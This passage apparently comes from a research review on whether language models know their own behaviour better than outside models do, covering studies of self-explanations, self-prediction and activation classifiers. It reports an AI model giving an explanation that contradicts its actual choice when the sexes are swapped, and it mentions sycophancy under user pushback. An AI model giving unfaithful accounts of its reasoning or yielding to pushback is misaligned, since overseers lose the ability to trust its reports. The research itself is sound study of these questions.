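A self-report can also take the form of an explanation. In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 models made yes-or-no judgments, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a similar case, such as the same patient at a different age. The investigators measured how much the explanation helped by

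$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions with and without the explanation. Raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent would score 33 percent, because it removes a third of the errors. The models' explanations scored between 11 and 37 percent.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points in all five families they tested. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. It fell even for Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering and so could not have drawn on a private record of it.

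The advantage of self-explanations over outside explanations is also small, since the outside explanations provided about 90 percent of the benefit. If predictors start at 70 percent accuracy, an extra 4.3 points on this measure means about 1.3 more correct predictions in every 100. Between 5 and 15 percent of self-explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. But when the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve into the four men.

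In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found no such advantage. They collected examples of surprising behavior from realistic prompts, then edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

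Models were then trained to say whether a given edit would change their behavior. They improved considerably and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger outside model that had read the same conversation. To test for privileged access, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

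### Whether different targets explain the disagreement

Much of the disagreement disappears if a model has some access to the response it is about to give but little to its habits across many situations. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its response and then report a property of it, such as the second character. A model can't do this for a long story or for a rate across many situations. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Blandfort and Pawar that training on single responses hardly improved predictions of rates.

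But this can't be the whole explanation. If a model could foresee each of its responses, averaging its predictions over 20 items should give a good estimate of the rate. Self-prediction from the exact items works this way, but it showed almost no self-specific advantage, and training on single responses didn't reliably improve it. The advantage may be limited to simple features of the next response, such as a word or a letter, and may not extend to whether the model will hold its position after a user objects. The lack of a self-advantage for sycophancy in the study by Binder and colleagues is consistent with this explanation.

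Agreement between models may also hide some self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Over all questions, a model's own activity had no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions, so information that predicted one model's correctness usually predicted the other's too. Among questions that only one model answered correctly, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

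That figure probably overstates the advantage. On questions where exactly one of the two models is right, any sign that the outside model will succeed is a sign that the other will fail, so this selection puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage. The classifiers also read the models' internal activity directly, and a model may contain information that it can't put into an answer. Selecting cases where the models differ would still be useful for testing self-reports. In the pushback test, an investigator could set a cutoff in advance and separately score the predictions for subjects where the model's measured rate is at least that far from the average of its peers.

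The conflict between Mayne and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both studied how a change to the input affects a particular decision. The choice of models may explain the conflict. Mayne and colleagues used the three strongest models in each family, while Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access only in models with 8 billion parameters. Binder and colleagues likewise found almost no self-advantage in GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested. Karvonen and colleagues may also have missed an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues found. Running both tests on the same large models would show which explanation is right.
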